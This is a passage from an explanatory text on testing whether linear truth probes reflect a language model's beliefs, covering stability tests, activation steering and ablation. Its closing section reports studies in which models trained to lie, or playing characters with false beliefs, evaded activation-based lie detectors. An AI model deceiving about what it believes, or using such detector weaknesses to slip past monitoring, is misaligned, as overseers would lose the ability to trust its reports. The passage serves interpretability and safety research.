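Another way to test a belief is to see whether it survives a change in which other statements count as true. P-StaT, the framework that Dies and colleagues used to compare invented and fictional statements, does this in two ways. In the prompting version, a model reads 100 invented or fictional statements and is then asked whether a real statement is true, false or neither. The table gives the share of real truths that a model had accepted but no longer called true after this prompt, as a median across 21 models.

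| Statements placed in the prompt | Cities | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with letter patterns from real statements | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Invented, with letter patterns from fiction | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| From fiction | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 0.17 | 0.29 |

In the probing version, Dies and colleagues retrained the probe with the same kinds of statement labelled "true". The share of factually true statements that the probe no longer classified as true stayed below 0.02 for cities, 0.04 for medicines and 0.08 for word definitions.

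Unlike prompting, retraining a probe leaves the model's activations unchanged, so the low probing figures do not show that the model's beliefs are stable. They suggest that training a probe partly on resolved outcomes with unfamiliar names would push few settled facts across the line between true and not true. However, a score could fall from 0.95 to 0.60 without crossing that line. Testers should compare the scores of settled facts before and after adding such material, especially those of obscure facts, since claims about rare concepts recurred among the lost truths in 15 of the 21 models. The prompting figures are a further reason to present post-cutoff statements one at a time.

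### Whether the model uses what the probe reads

To test for use, a tester can change the activation along the probe's direction and see what happens to the model's forecasts. With weights w and activation h, the altered activation is

h′ = h + αw / |w|²

This raises the probe's weighted sum by exactly α. Moving a score from 0.3 to 0.6 takes α = 1.25. Suppose the model gives one of three candidates a 30% chance, and the tester makes this change where the model reads the statement that this candidate won. If the score is the model's degree of belief, several things should follow:

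- The model's stated probability for that candidate should rise towards 0.6, and the combined probability of the other two should fall towards 0.4.
- Forecasts that depend on the result, such as who will choose the cabinet, should change accordingly.
- Advice should change too. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella for a walk in the rain, after a change that makes it treat "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false.
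- Forecasts about unrelated matters should stay the same.

A change in the first item alone would be weak evidence, because the direction might only make the model more likely to answer "yes" or give high numbers. The tester should include questions where "no" is the answer that favours the candidate, and repeat the test with random directions of the same length. In the ConfabQA steering experiments, forcing a single opening word produced about as many refusals as changing the activations, which shows why such controls are needed.

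The tester can also remove the signal rather than add to it. Subtracting w · (h − μ) times w / |w|² from h sets every score to 0.5. If the model relies on this direction, its forecasts should become less accurate, or at least separate likely events from unlikely ones less well. Removing the signal comes closer to showing what the model normally uses, because adding a large amount can produce activations that never occur in ordinary text.

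A null result has several possible explanations. The probe may be reading a by-product that the model doesn't use. The model may also have copied the information to other tokens before the change, or may store it in several directions. If the model reasons before answering, it may produce a new forecast from the evidence in the prompt. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* finds that models' beliefs change meaningfully as they deliberate, so a score taken at the end of a statement may not match the later forecast.

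If the intervention doesn't change the model's forecasts, it helps to repeat it on settled facts, at the same layer and with the same prompt. If the model's answers about settled facts do change, the model probably doesn't use that direction in the same way for uncertain events. If they don't change either, the test provides little evidence about forecasts.

Comparing scores with behaviour is easier than intervening but gives weaker evidence. In Dies and colleagues' study of graded stability, a simulated user repeatedly challenged the model's answers. The study compared statements that had similar probe scores but differed in stability, meaning how often a statement's score stayed high when "Given x" was placed before it, for other statements x. Less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of 36 combinations of model and subject, but the 95% interval for the difference was entirely above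 zero in only 11. This result, like the one from removing news articles from a forecasting model's prompt, shows that scores and behaviour are related, but not that the model uses the probe's direction.

### Whether a well-behaved score is enough

For many purposes, it may not matter whether the score is a belief. A publisher deciding which of a model's claims to check first needs a score that separates likely errors from likely truths. If the score does this on new events, month after month, it is useful even if the model never uses the information the score is based on. Herrmann and Levinstein themselves accept that people can sometimes trust a system without examining its internals, for example if its uncertainty estimates are reliable.

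The argument is weaker when the goal is to find out whether a model is hiding something. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 reasoning models trained to say the opposite of what they believed, and verified those beliefs in the models' written reasoning. All the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support high-confidence claims about what models believe.

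von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, found a similar weakness when models played characters with false beliefs, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character.

The publisher can keep checking the score against new outcomes and stop using it when it fails. An investigator who suspects that a model is concealing its real forecast can't check the score against that forecast, because the eventual outcome doesn't show what the model expected. The investigator therefore needs evidence that the model uses what the probe reads.
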